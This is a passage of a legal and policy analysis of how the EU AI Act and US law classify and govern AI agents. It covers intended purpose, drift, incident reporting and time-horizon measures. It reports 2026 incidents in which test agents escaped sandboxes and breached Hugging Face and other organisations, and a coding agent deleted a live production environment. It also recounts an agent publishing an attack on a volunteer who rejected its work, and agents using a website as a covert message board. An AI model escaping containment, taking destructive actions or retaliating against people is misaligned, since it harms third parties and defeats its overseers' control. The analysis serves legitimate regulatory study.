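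Products also change faster than statutes. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, told ERR News that many chatbots can already act as agents, so the same system may hold a conversation and then carry out a task. A law that attached duties to "agents" would have to specify when such a chatbot counts as an agent.

Defining an agent matters less for a liability law. If Congress made it an offence to recklessly release software that breaks into computers, courts would rarely have to decide whether the software was an agent. But that also weakens the argument for separate agent rules, because there is less reason to limit a rule to agents the more it depends on conduct.

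### Overlap with existing law

Dickinson Wright lists many American laws that already apply to AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract can bind a company even if software made it and no person reviewed it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Courts have also let plaintiffs pursue product liability claims over a chatbot and a discrimination claim against the maker of hiring software.

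So a new statute saying that the office agent's orders generally bind the firm would add little, but hacking law does seem to have a gap concerning intent. The existing act already lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if they show that the access was intentional. A short amendment might fix this without creating a separate body of agent law.

The new proposals also overlap with each other. Warner's draft and the Stop Rogue AI Act would both have NIST work on ways to verify an agent's identity, with a deadline of 180 days under Warner's draft and a year under the Stop Rogue AI Act. One set of standards could probably serve both, but someone would have to coordinate the work. Otherwise, a vendor might have to identify the same agent differently for a shopping platform and a government customer.

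### Harm that liability comes too late for

Liability usually applies after something has gone wrong. Hawley responds that developers would train agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. This is plausible for a large developer with a lot to lose, but less so for a small operator that couldn't pay for the damage. Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention if an agent shuts down a hospital's emergency room.

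Contracts could weaken the incentive further. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes the provider's AI makes. If courts enforce such terms, much of the civil cost may fall on the firm that bought the office agent, even though that firm can't retrain the model. Criminal liability is harder to shift by contract, which is one argument for including it in the bill.

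The power to block attempted offences in court would allow some earlier action. A July bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran goes further and would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. However, the bill regulates models rather than agents, and officials would still need to notice the danger in time.

Some harm may never lead to a claim because the person harmed doesn't know about it. A supplier can find traces of a break-in on its server, but an applicant whom the office agent ranks 140th out of 200 sees only a rejection, so she can't easily sue over bias in the ranking. Under a high-risk tier, the provider has to look for bias before the agent ranks anyone, so the check doesn't depend on her discovering it.

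## Can a stated purpose classify an agent that can be given any goal?

The office agent's vendor has to check the agent's rankings for bias only if the agent is a high-risk system. Under Annex III, that depends on what the vendor says the agent is for. This test works well for software with one job. If existing categories do cover agents, the test also has to work for a product that customers can give a new goal every day.

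### What counts as the intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including the circumstances in which customers are supposed to use it. The definition refers only to the provider's material, not to what customers actually do. Mondaq notes that a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. A spreadsheet assistant sold for stock control is not high-risk, even if the vendor suspects that a few customers will use it to score job applicants.

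On these definitions alone, the provider of a general-purpose agent could avoid the high-risk tier by never mentioning a particular use. Paragraph 12 of the draft high-risk guidelines is meant to prevent this. The European Commission would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation together. If these documents present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including those uses, particularly ones that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't help if the provider's examples or marketing in effect promote them.

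The aim is sensible, but paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with the definitions. The Commission accepts that foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose, then uses foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. The best defence of the paragraph is that a vendor who advertises an agent for "any office task" has specified hiring, because hiring is an office task. This is less persuasive if the vendor promises only "help with everyday paperwork", since that vendor could argue that the Commission is counting uses it merely forgot to exclude as uses it specified.

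Paragraph 12 may also change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

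### Three ways to sell the office agent

Suppose the vendor is choosing between three sets of sales material. If paragraph 12 survives, the likely results are:

| What the vendor says | Is the agent high-risk when sold? | Who is the provider if the firm ranks job applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| "Give it any office task", with no exclusions | Yes | The vendor |
| The same advertising, but the terms of service forbid hiring | Probably | Probably the vendor |
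| All material excludes hiring and every other high-risk use, and the product blocks them | No | The firm |

If the vendor excludes no uses, it has the full set of high-risk duties for every copy it sells, including copies that only buy cardboard. It would have to consider hiring and other plausible uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or marking exams. The firm would be an ordinary deployer, since ranking applicants would be one of the uses the vendor sold the agent for.

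If the vendor excludes hiring only in its terms of service, the exclusion has no effect when its website shows a recruiter working through CVs. The vendor has a better argument if the website never mentions recruitment, but the phrase "any office task" still contradicts the terms, and the Commission expects providers to describe limits consistently across all their material. The terms also don't exclude credit scoring or exam marking.

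The consistent exclusion keeps the agent out of the high-risk tier. Paragraph 12 deals with what the provider communicates, so consistent documents might be enough even without a technical block. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) raises a similar question about Article 25, under which a vendor can forbid customers to turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr wants guidance on how strong the technical safeguards must be if regulators consider them necessary. Regulators probably should require them, because adding a sentence to a manual takes the vendor almost no effort and may not stop anybody.

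Most vendors would presumably exclude high-risk uses in their documents, because a lawyer could make that change in a few days, while assessing one agent for employment, credit and education would be expensive. A vendor that wanted recruiters as customers could sell them a separate version that it had assessed for hiring. So although paragraph 12 could in theory make most general agents high-risk, its main effect would probably be that vendors add disclaimers, and the duties would then fall on customers who ignored those disclaimers.

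### How the duties pass to the customer

A firm that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), which applies when someone changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Schnurr explains that this applies even if the firm doesn't alter the software.

The European Union amended Article 25 in 2026 to specify what help the original provider must give the new one. This includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. As under the 2024 Act, vendors that forbid high-risk changes are exempt, so the wording that keeps a vendor out of the high-risk tier can also release the vendor from helping a customer who enters that tier.

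Article 25(4) may give the firm another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. It has no exemption for a supplier that prohibited high-risk use, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether a vendor released by another paragraph still has duties under this one. Even if the vendor does, a small firm would have trouble negotiating an agreement about a use that breaches the vendor's terms.

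A defender of the Act can reasonably call this fair when the firm deliberately chose to use the agent for hiring, but many cases will be less clear. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. The HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they have the assistant summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. At a university, lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand against those solutions.

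It is uncertain whether either organisation has changed the assistant's purpose. If a few prompts are enough to change it, many employers will become providers without knowing it. If the law requires a formal decision, an assistant could shape a company's hiring for years without anyone assessing it. The vendor may not learn of the change either. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to report it, and a vendor with many customers may see little of what they do.

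### When the agent changes its own purpose

In the case of the cleaners, nobody chose the high-risk use. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a person who modified the purpose, and Schnurr concludes that the provision is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The draft's rule on linked agents doesn't help, since it also requires an intended high-risk purpose.

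Paragraph 12 would cover the cleaners' case if the vendor had not excluded any uses, because the Commission could treat the ranking as part of what the vendor intended. But if the vendor excluded uses like this ranking everywhere and built a block that failed, it didn't intend the ranking, and the firm didn't ask for it. In that case, under the Act's wording, there may be no provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent has done something the Act lists as a high-risk use.

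Faroldi thinks the problem is more fundamental than responsibility for one task. In his policy brief, he gives a separate reason why agents violate each of the three assumptions behind the Act's risk assessments.

The Act assumes that a product has a stable purpose, but a general agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. "Helping users" is too broad to guide a risk assessment, and any purpose narrow enough to guide one would misdescribe the product. The Act also assumes that foreseeable misuses are limited, as they are for a coffee machine, but a coding agent can combine its actions into sequences that no developer anticipated. Finally, a risk assessor needs reasonably stable estimates of the likelihood and severity of each harm, and an agent can change both by sending an email or starting a transaction.

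Faroldi doesn't think better data or more testing would solve this, because the difficulty comes from generality itself. He also doubts that the rules on general-purpose models fill the gap, because they still depend on the developer foreseeing harm.

This argument is stronger against the Act's risk assessments than against its way of classifying products. To classify the office agent, a regulator needs to know whether the vendor offers it for ranking people, not everything else it might do. A vendor can also sell a narrower product than the underlying model would allow. But Faroldi's objection is hard to answer when the vendor advertises an agent for any office task. Paragraph 12 would put that agent in the high-risk tier, where the vendor would have to manage the risks of a purpose too broad to assess properly. In practice, the rule would mostly push vendors to sell narrower agents, which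 may be its best justification.

### Faroldi's two ways forward

Faroldi would regulate bounded agents and general agents differently. A bounded agent is one that works in a sufficiently closed environment, such as a coding agent restricted to an isolated test system. An assessor could measure the risk of a bounded agent and its environment together. One measure is the expected gap between what the agent does and what an ideal agent would do. Another is the sum of the agent's possible violations of fixed constraints, each weighted by its probability.

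The second measure could work for a restricted office agent. Suppose an assessor gives overspending a harm score of 10 and ranking a person a score of 100. If the agent has a 2% chance of overspending during a task and a 0.5% chance of ranking somebody, its total risk is

0.02 × 10 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.7.

Ranking accounts for 0.5 of this, although it happens a quarter as often. The constraint against ranking people applies whatever the agent's task is, so the assessor doesn't need the agent to have an intended purpose. But somebody has to estimate that 0.5%, and Faroldi accepts that nobody can do this for a truly general agent.

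For general agents, Faroldi looks to how societies govern people. The law gives people obligations and holds them accountable, rather than assigning them an intended purpose and listing their foreseeable misuses. He thinks this is possible because people respond to reasons, behave too unpredictably for physical constraints alone to control them, and have minds that others can't inspect well enough to tell whether they accept a rule or merely comply with it. He believes that sufficiently general agents meet the same conditions, and that developers should design them to treat legal rules as reasons for action instead of drawbacks to weigh against gains.

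This proposal is less convincing. Faroldi says that agents will respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but much of the dispute is about whether developers can design them properly. His point about hidden motives also implies that the design would be hard to verify, because a regulator couldn't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it accepted the law or was just complying for now. To compensate for harm, Faroldi suggests studying mandatory insurance and backstop liability for developers, which are duties for companies, not agents.

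He recommends four steps:

- The AI Office should commission an independent study of whether providers can meaningfully apply Article 9 to agents already on the market.
- Standards bodies should develop a separate risk assessment for agents, based on the probability that they violate constraints over a whole sequence of actions.
- The next Code of Practice should distinguish safeguards for agents from safeguards for simpler tools, and require or encourage checks that an agent's goals stay stable and adversarial tests of its action sequences.
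- The Commission should study what laws and institutions would be needed for very general agents, including who would pay for the harm they cause.

The study of Article 9 seems the most useful starting point. Faroldi's case is mainly conceptual, and assessing a few real products would show how far the three assumptions fail.

### Drift and substantial modification

The intended purpose also matters after a high-risk system goes on sale, because it is part of the baseline for judging later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. (Schnurr points out that, under the Commission's general guidance on product rules, the provider needn't repeat tests on parts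 that the change doesn't affect.)

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. It is hard to decide how precisely the provider must predict what the system will learn.

Suppose the vendor sells an assessed version of the office agent for hiring and writes in its file that the agent "adapts to recruiters' feedback". Over several months, the agent learns that recruiters often reject people with gaps in their CVs, and it begins to score such applicants lower. The vendor can say that it foresaw this change because it documented learning from feedback. A regulator can answer that the vendor foresaw learning in general but never assessed this change, which could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. Vendors have an incentive to describe expected changes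 broadly, so Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice.

Ordinary updates raise similar questions, such as when a vendor replaces the underlying model or a recruiter changes the scoring weights in a settings menu. One system's update can also affect another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide when to warn staff about a patient. A planned update improves the first system but gives the second a kind of input that nobody tested it on. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, but the second may now give worse warnings.

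Small changes can also add up. Suppose the hiring agent's assessment allows the proportion of older applicants who reach the shortlist to move by two percentage points with each update. If twelve monthly updates each lower it by one point, it falls from 30% to 18% without any single update exceeding the limit. A limit measured from the original 30% would have caught the problem in the third month. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether minor updates have together become substantial, but warns about the added cost and would normally leave routine updates alone. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which his paper appears, and they would benefit from lenient rules on updates.)

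An agent outside the high-risk tier has no such baseline, because the law doesn't require an initial conformity assessment for it. If the office agent gradually learns that comparing individual contractors saves money, there is no assessment to check this change against. So the law does the least to address drift in the agents most likely to move into a new use.

Drift also widens the gap left by the transitional rule for systems already on the market. A hiring agent whose accumulated memories change its behavior may still have the same design, so it could keep its exemption from the high-risk duties.

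### What would settle the question

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments. They could clarify whether an exclusion needs a technical block behind it, how much use by HR staff changes an assistant's purpose, and how precisely a provider must predict what an agent will learn. The case of the cleaners would be harder to resolve through guidelines, because Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies the purpose, and guidelines can't extend it to a case where nobody did.

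A court ruling would carry more weight. A likely case is a vendor challenging a decision that its general agent is high-risk, but this probably won't happen before the duties apply in December 2027, and a judgment would take longer. If the Court of Justice held that intended purpose means only what a provider has specified, vendors could avoid the high-risk tier by not specifying a high-risk purpose. Those who argue that existing categories cover agents would then lose their best answer to the problem of general-purpose agents.

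Enforcement could matter just as much, because providers classify their own systems. An authority could accept a consistent set of exclusions without checking them, or it could ask for evidence that the block works and look at how customers use the system. If authorities only read the documents, paragraph 12 will lead providers to write longer manuals but change little else.

Legislators could also borrow from the new ban on intimate and child abuse imagery, which a provider can break without intending the output if its safeguards are inadequate. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

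A similar rule for agents would make a vendor responsible if its product foreseeably and repeatedly entered a high-risk use without adequate safeguards. This would suit the cleaners' case, because nobody would have to prove that the vendor or the manager intended the ranking. It would also be easier to write than a general rule against harmful agent behaviour, because Annex III already describes the high-risk uses. However, it would require amending the Act itself. The Commission couldn't just add uses to Annex III, because each new entry would still depend on what the provider intended.

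## Would the existing categories have caught the agent incidents of 2026?

The cleaners are invented, but AI agents did real damage in 2026, so we can test the Act's categories against those incidents. Here, a category catches an incident if it places a duty on someone who could have prevented or reported the harm. Coverage by the Act in general isn't enough, because its definition of an AI system includes nearly every agent.

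The six cases below are among the best known. Four apparently involve agents that AI developers were running themselves, mostly in tests, and two involve agents doing ordinary software work. (One of these two dates from December 2025.)

### What happened

The largest attack came in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which investigated afterwards, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents seem to have done this without express instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5.6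 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. According to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a model for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

Two months earlier, an attack involving hundreds of software packages had hit RubyGems, a public registry for programmers, which had to temporarily stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disputes part of this, saying its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

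Dickinson Wright also reports that agents, apparently OpenAI's, targeted an Australian government website containing health information. The potential victims were patients. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the models access to the real internet when they should have been in a simulation. Anadolu Agency reported that the models included Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal Anthropic model. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had similarly entered three companies' systems during a test.

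The two remaining incidents happened outside tests. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a production environment, the software and servers in actual use. This caused a 13-hour outage in one region of Amazon's cloud service. The other agent used OpenClaw, a freely available program for running agents. In February, after a volunteer on a software project rejected the agent's contribution, it wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

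The table applies the Act's categories to each case as if all of its duties had already been in force:

| Incident | In an Annex III area? | Bias or transparency duty? | Systemic-risk duties? | On the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; disputed for the unreleased model | One model was, one wasn't |
| RubyGems | No | No | Yes if OpenAI had released the model; otherwise disputed | Unclear |
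| Australian health site | No | No | Yes if OpenAI had released the model; otherwise disputed | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No | No | Yes for released models; disputed for the internal one | At least one model wasn't |
| Kiro outage | Probably not | No | Only for the underlying model's developer, if the model is advanced enough | Yes |
| OpenClaw article | No | Perhaps transparency | Only for the underlying model's developer, if the model is advanced enough | The software was publicly available |

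### Why the high-risk list misses them

Annex III classifies a system by the use its provider intends, and no provider intended these incidents. OpenAI intended its agents to attack computers only inside the sandbox, and testing cyberattacks isn't a listed use.

The Australian case shows that the Annex III list has little to do with who gets hurt. It covers systems that public authorities use to decide who can get benefits and health services. An AI system that an EU health agency used to assess claims would therefore be high-risk, but an agent that tried to break into the agency's website would not be, even though it could expose the records of everyone who had ever made a claim.

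Kiro comes closest to a listed use, because Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A regulator could argue that this covers an agent able to delete part of a major cloud service. The argument is weak for Kiro, which is a general tool for writing and running code, because the ability to cause an outage is little reason to call it a safety component. It would be stronger for an agent whose vendor sold it specifically to keep such infrastructure running.

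The high-risk tier would probably not have covered any of the six agents even if its duties had not been postponed.

Bias rules are irrelevant because none of the agents sorted people unfairly. The transparency rules might have applied to the OpenClaw agent, which published an article and dealt with a human volunteer, but they took effect in August, six months after the article appeared. They would also have done little for the volunteer, because labeling the article as written by software would have left the accusations online. If a hobbyist was running the agent for personal reasons, that person may not count as a deployer under the Act.

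### A close match with the systemic-risk duties

The duties on developers of the most advanced models fit the laboratory incidents much better. These developers must address risks that include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Hugging Face attack would be hard to describe without using one of those two terms, so the Act's drafters anticipated it well, at least in subject matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice.

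The Act covers this type of risk, but it is much vaguer about what a developer should have done. It requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing when the incidents happened. More testing of the same kind would have created more chances for an escape. The companies lacked a secure place to test and a way to notice quickly that an agent had left it.

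In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says regulators should clarify which safeguards they could demand, potentially including restrictions on internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem. Such restrictions would have been relevant to both companies' tests.

In Anthropic's case, a contractor, Irregular, reportedly made the configuration error, but the systemic-risk duties directly bind only the model's developer. This is defensible, because Anthropic chose Irregular and could have required it to check the connection. However, it means a developer must supervise its testers about as carefully as it tests its models.

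The systemic-risk duties are a poor match for Kiro and the OpenClaw agent. They would apply to the developer of the underlying model, and only if the model was advanced enough. Even then, deleting one company's servers or insulting one volunteer doesn't look like the large-scale harm these duties are meant to prevent.

### Models still in testing

The most common qualification in the table is "disputed", because lawyers disagree about whether the Act's rules apply to a model that its developer hasn't released. The disagreement matters because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model with the broadest role in the Hugging Face attack.

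The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Commission's position predates the attacks. In *Generally Speaking* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter told clients in August 2025 that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from pre-training and includes all later development.

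Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service", so it is unclear how its powers work before either has happened. Article 2(8) strengthens this objection by excluding research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and one could argue that an agent turns a laboratory test into a real-world one as soon as it enters another company's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a provider does to gather data about a system, which fits an accident poorly.

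The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which, as KultureGeek points out, requires providers to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models, as well as their sale and use. That requirement would achieve little if it began only on the day of release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, suggests the Commission could accept that the Act exempts research and still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

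A Commission official describes the rule differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This could mean that the duties apply from pre-training but the Commission enforces them only after an escape, which would be a reasonable use of a small staff. But if the Act itself becomes applicable only at the moment of escape, the developer had no duty under it beforehand, when a duty to prevent the escape would have been most useful.

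The dispute is narrower than it first appears, partly because a developer can place a model on the market without selling it to the public. According to Freshfields, the test is whether the developer has made the model available in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, and the Commission's examples include some internal uses. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that whatever they keep in-house is outside the Act.

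The second is that versions of a model can come from the same pre-training run. If the Commission counts everything after that run as a single lifecycle, an internal version of a model already on sale is arguably the same model. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters would then be easy to include, though a model from a new pre-training run would be harder.

The Commission seems to have the better argument about duties but the weaker one about remedies. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but none of these does much about a model that isn't in the EU market. Pandit adds that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. A fine doesn't have this problem, but a fined company would presumably raise all of these objections in court.

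### What the AI Office has done

The Commission could not investigate model developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). All six incidents happened before that date. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

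Before then, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the companies told the Commission about the July incidents before announcing them.

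On 29 August, the AI Office sent two sets of information requests. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. The other, which was unrelated to agents, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq explains that the requests are legally binding and that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

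The Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk reports that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

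Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. There have been no fines.

Four months is a short time for a regulator that has just acquired its powers, especially one with so few people to evaluate models. But a regulator's questions don't restrain an agent, and so far the most visible restraint has come from the companies. In its defence against a lawsuit over the incidents, for example, OpenAI points out that it slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

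### The report that OpenAI did not file

The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but independent researchers had made it public. Euractiv adds that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack. The company filed no report about another case, in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

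Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", under the provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on what counts as serious. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), lists four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
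- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack could qualify as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. The RubyGems incident is harder to classify, because temporarily closing a registry to new users isn't obviously serious harm. The Kiro outage might have affected critical infrastructure, but Amazon restored the service, so the disruption was not irreversible. That is an odd condition for a reporting rule, because a regulator would presumably want to hear about an outage before anyone knows whether it is permanent. The attack on the volunteer's reputation fits none of the four very well.

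*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only the worst cases. If so, the company is more cautious about reporting than it needs to be, because the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

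OpenAI may also not have known what its agents were doing in May. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have done, and that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press. A duty to report incidents without delay is of limited use if the company itself learns of them late.

American state laws might not have done better. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. Arnold and Llerena would instead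 base reporting on how much an incident could teach governments and the public about the risks. This is sensible, because applying the present definition often requires the information that a report would provide.

### Failures of classification and failures of enforcement

Critics of the AI Act cite these incidents as proof that its categories don't work for agents, while the Commission says it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. They are partly talking about different failures. A useful test is whether anyone would have had a relevant duty under the same Act if every duty had been in force and the regulator had been active. If so, the problem was enforcement rather than classification.

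By this test, the attacks involving released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were failures of enforcement. The companies already had duties concerning loss of control and cyberattacks, but no regulator could yet act if they neglected them. A new legal class for agents would not have helped much, because it would have added more duties that the same regulator would have had to enforce.

The Kiro and OpenClaw incidents look like failures of classification. Even if fully enforced, the present Act would have given Amazon no clear duty to stop its coding agent from deleting live systems, and the person running the OpenClaw agent would have had at most a duty to label its article. The tier discussed above, based on autonomy and access, could have included both agents if they were acting without approval. Critics can fairly reply that other laws already cover such harm. Amazon's customers have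 contracts, and a volunteer can sue for defamation if somebody can establish whose agent it was.

It is unclear whether the Act covered the unreleased models. If the Commission is right about testing, they were in the correct category and only enforcement was missing. If Gori's doubts are justified, the Act left out some of the most capable models at the stage when their developers knew least about them. A court could settle the question, or legislators could add a sentence saying that the systemic-risk duties apply before release. That amendment would be a smaller change than creating a class for agents and, judging by these incidents, probably a more useful one.

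None of this shows that enforcement would have prevented the attacks. OpenAI already had strong reasons to keep its agents away from Hugging Face without the threat of a fine, and the agents still reached it. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI since the attacks, one by a non-profit under California's hacking law and one by Florida's attorney general. A regulator's main advantage over these plaintiffs is that it can ask questions before anything goes wrong, but it can only do this well if it knows which tests a company is running.

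### The incidents nobody hears about

The six cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show that most harm from agents involves hacking or that the high-risk list is useless. People hear about an incident when a victim detects it, a company discloses it or a journalist finds out. Break-ins at companies like Hugging Face are therefore more likely to become known than unfair rankings of job applicants, who can seldom detect them.

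The AI developers in these cases are also under unusually close scrutiny. They test their models for dangerous behaviour, keep detailed logs and have outside researchers studying their agents. A small firm whose office agent wastes money or leaks a supplier's prices may never notice, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anybody. The recorded cases therefore reflect where people have looked more than where most agents cause trouble.

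Even the developers' own incidents are hard to count. Florida's lawsuit alleges that by late September, AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances of agents getting around their restrictions, though many of these may have been trivial. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission receives incident reports but doesn't have an overall picture. The companies' replies might give it a better one, but they can't include incidents the companies have missed.

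## Can autonomy and planning be measured well enough to set a legal tier?

A tier based on autonomy and access might have covered the Amazon coding agent that deleted live systems. But Amazon would have had to know beforehand that its agent belonged in that tier, and a regulator would have had to be able to check. Researchers and AI companies have published a good deal of data on what agents can do and how often people have to help them, but most of it measures something close to autonomy or planning rather than either one exactly.

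### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. The measure rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take such a person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

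A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents tend to be several times faster than people, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might need only one hour for a task that takes a person five.

METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, and an agent could work through that one fix at a time. Software that plans railway timetables years ahead would presumably fail all of METR's tasks. A law on long-term planning agents could therefore use time horizons to help judge how capable systems are, but not to decide which of them are planners.

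The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though often with less robust data. Horizons grew similarly across these areas but differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An office agent that can do five hours of debugging may therefore be unable to handle a negotiation of the same length.

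### A one-hour threshold

Suppose a law put every agent with a time horizon above one hour into a strict tier. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. It would therefore be in the strict tier if the law measured horizons at 50% success, but not if it measured them at 80%.

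A simple curve through those two points shows where the result changes. If *t* is the length of a task in minutes, the model's chance of success is about

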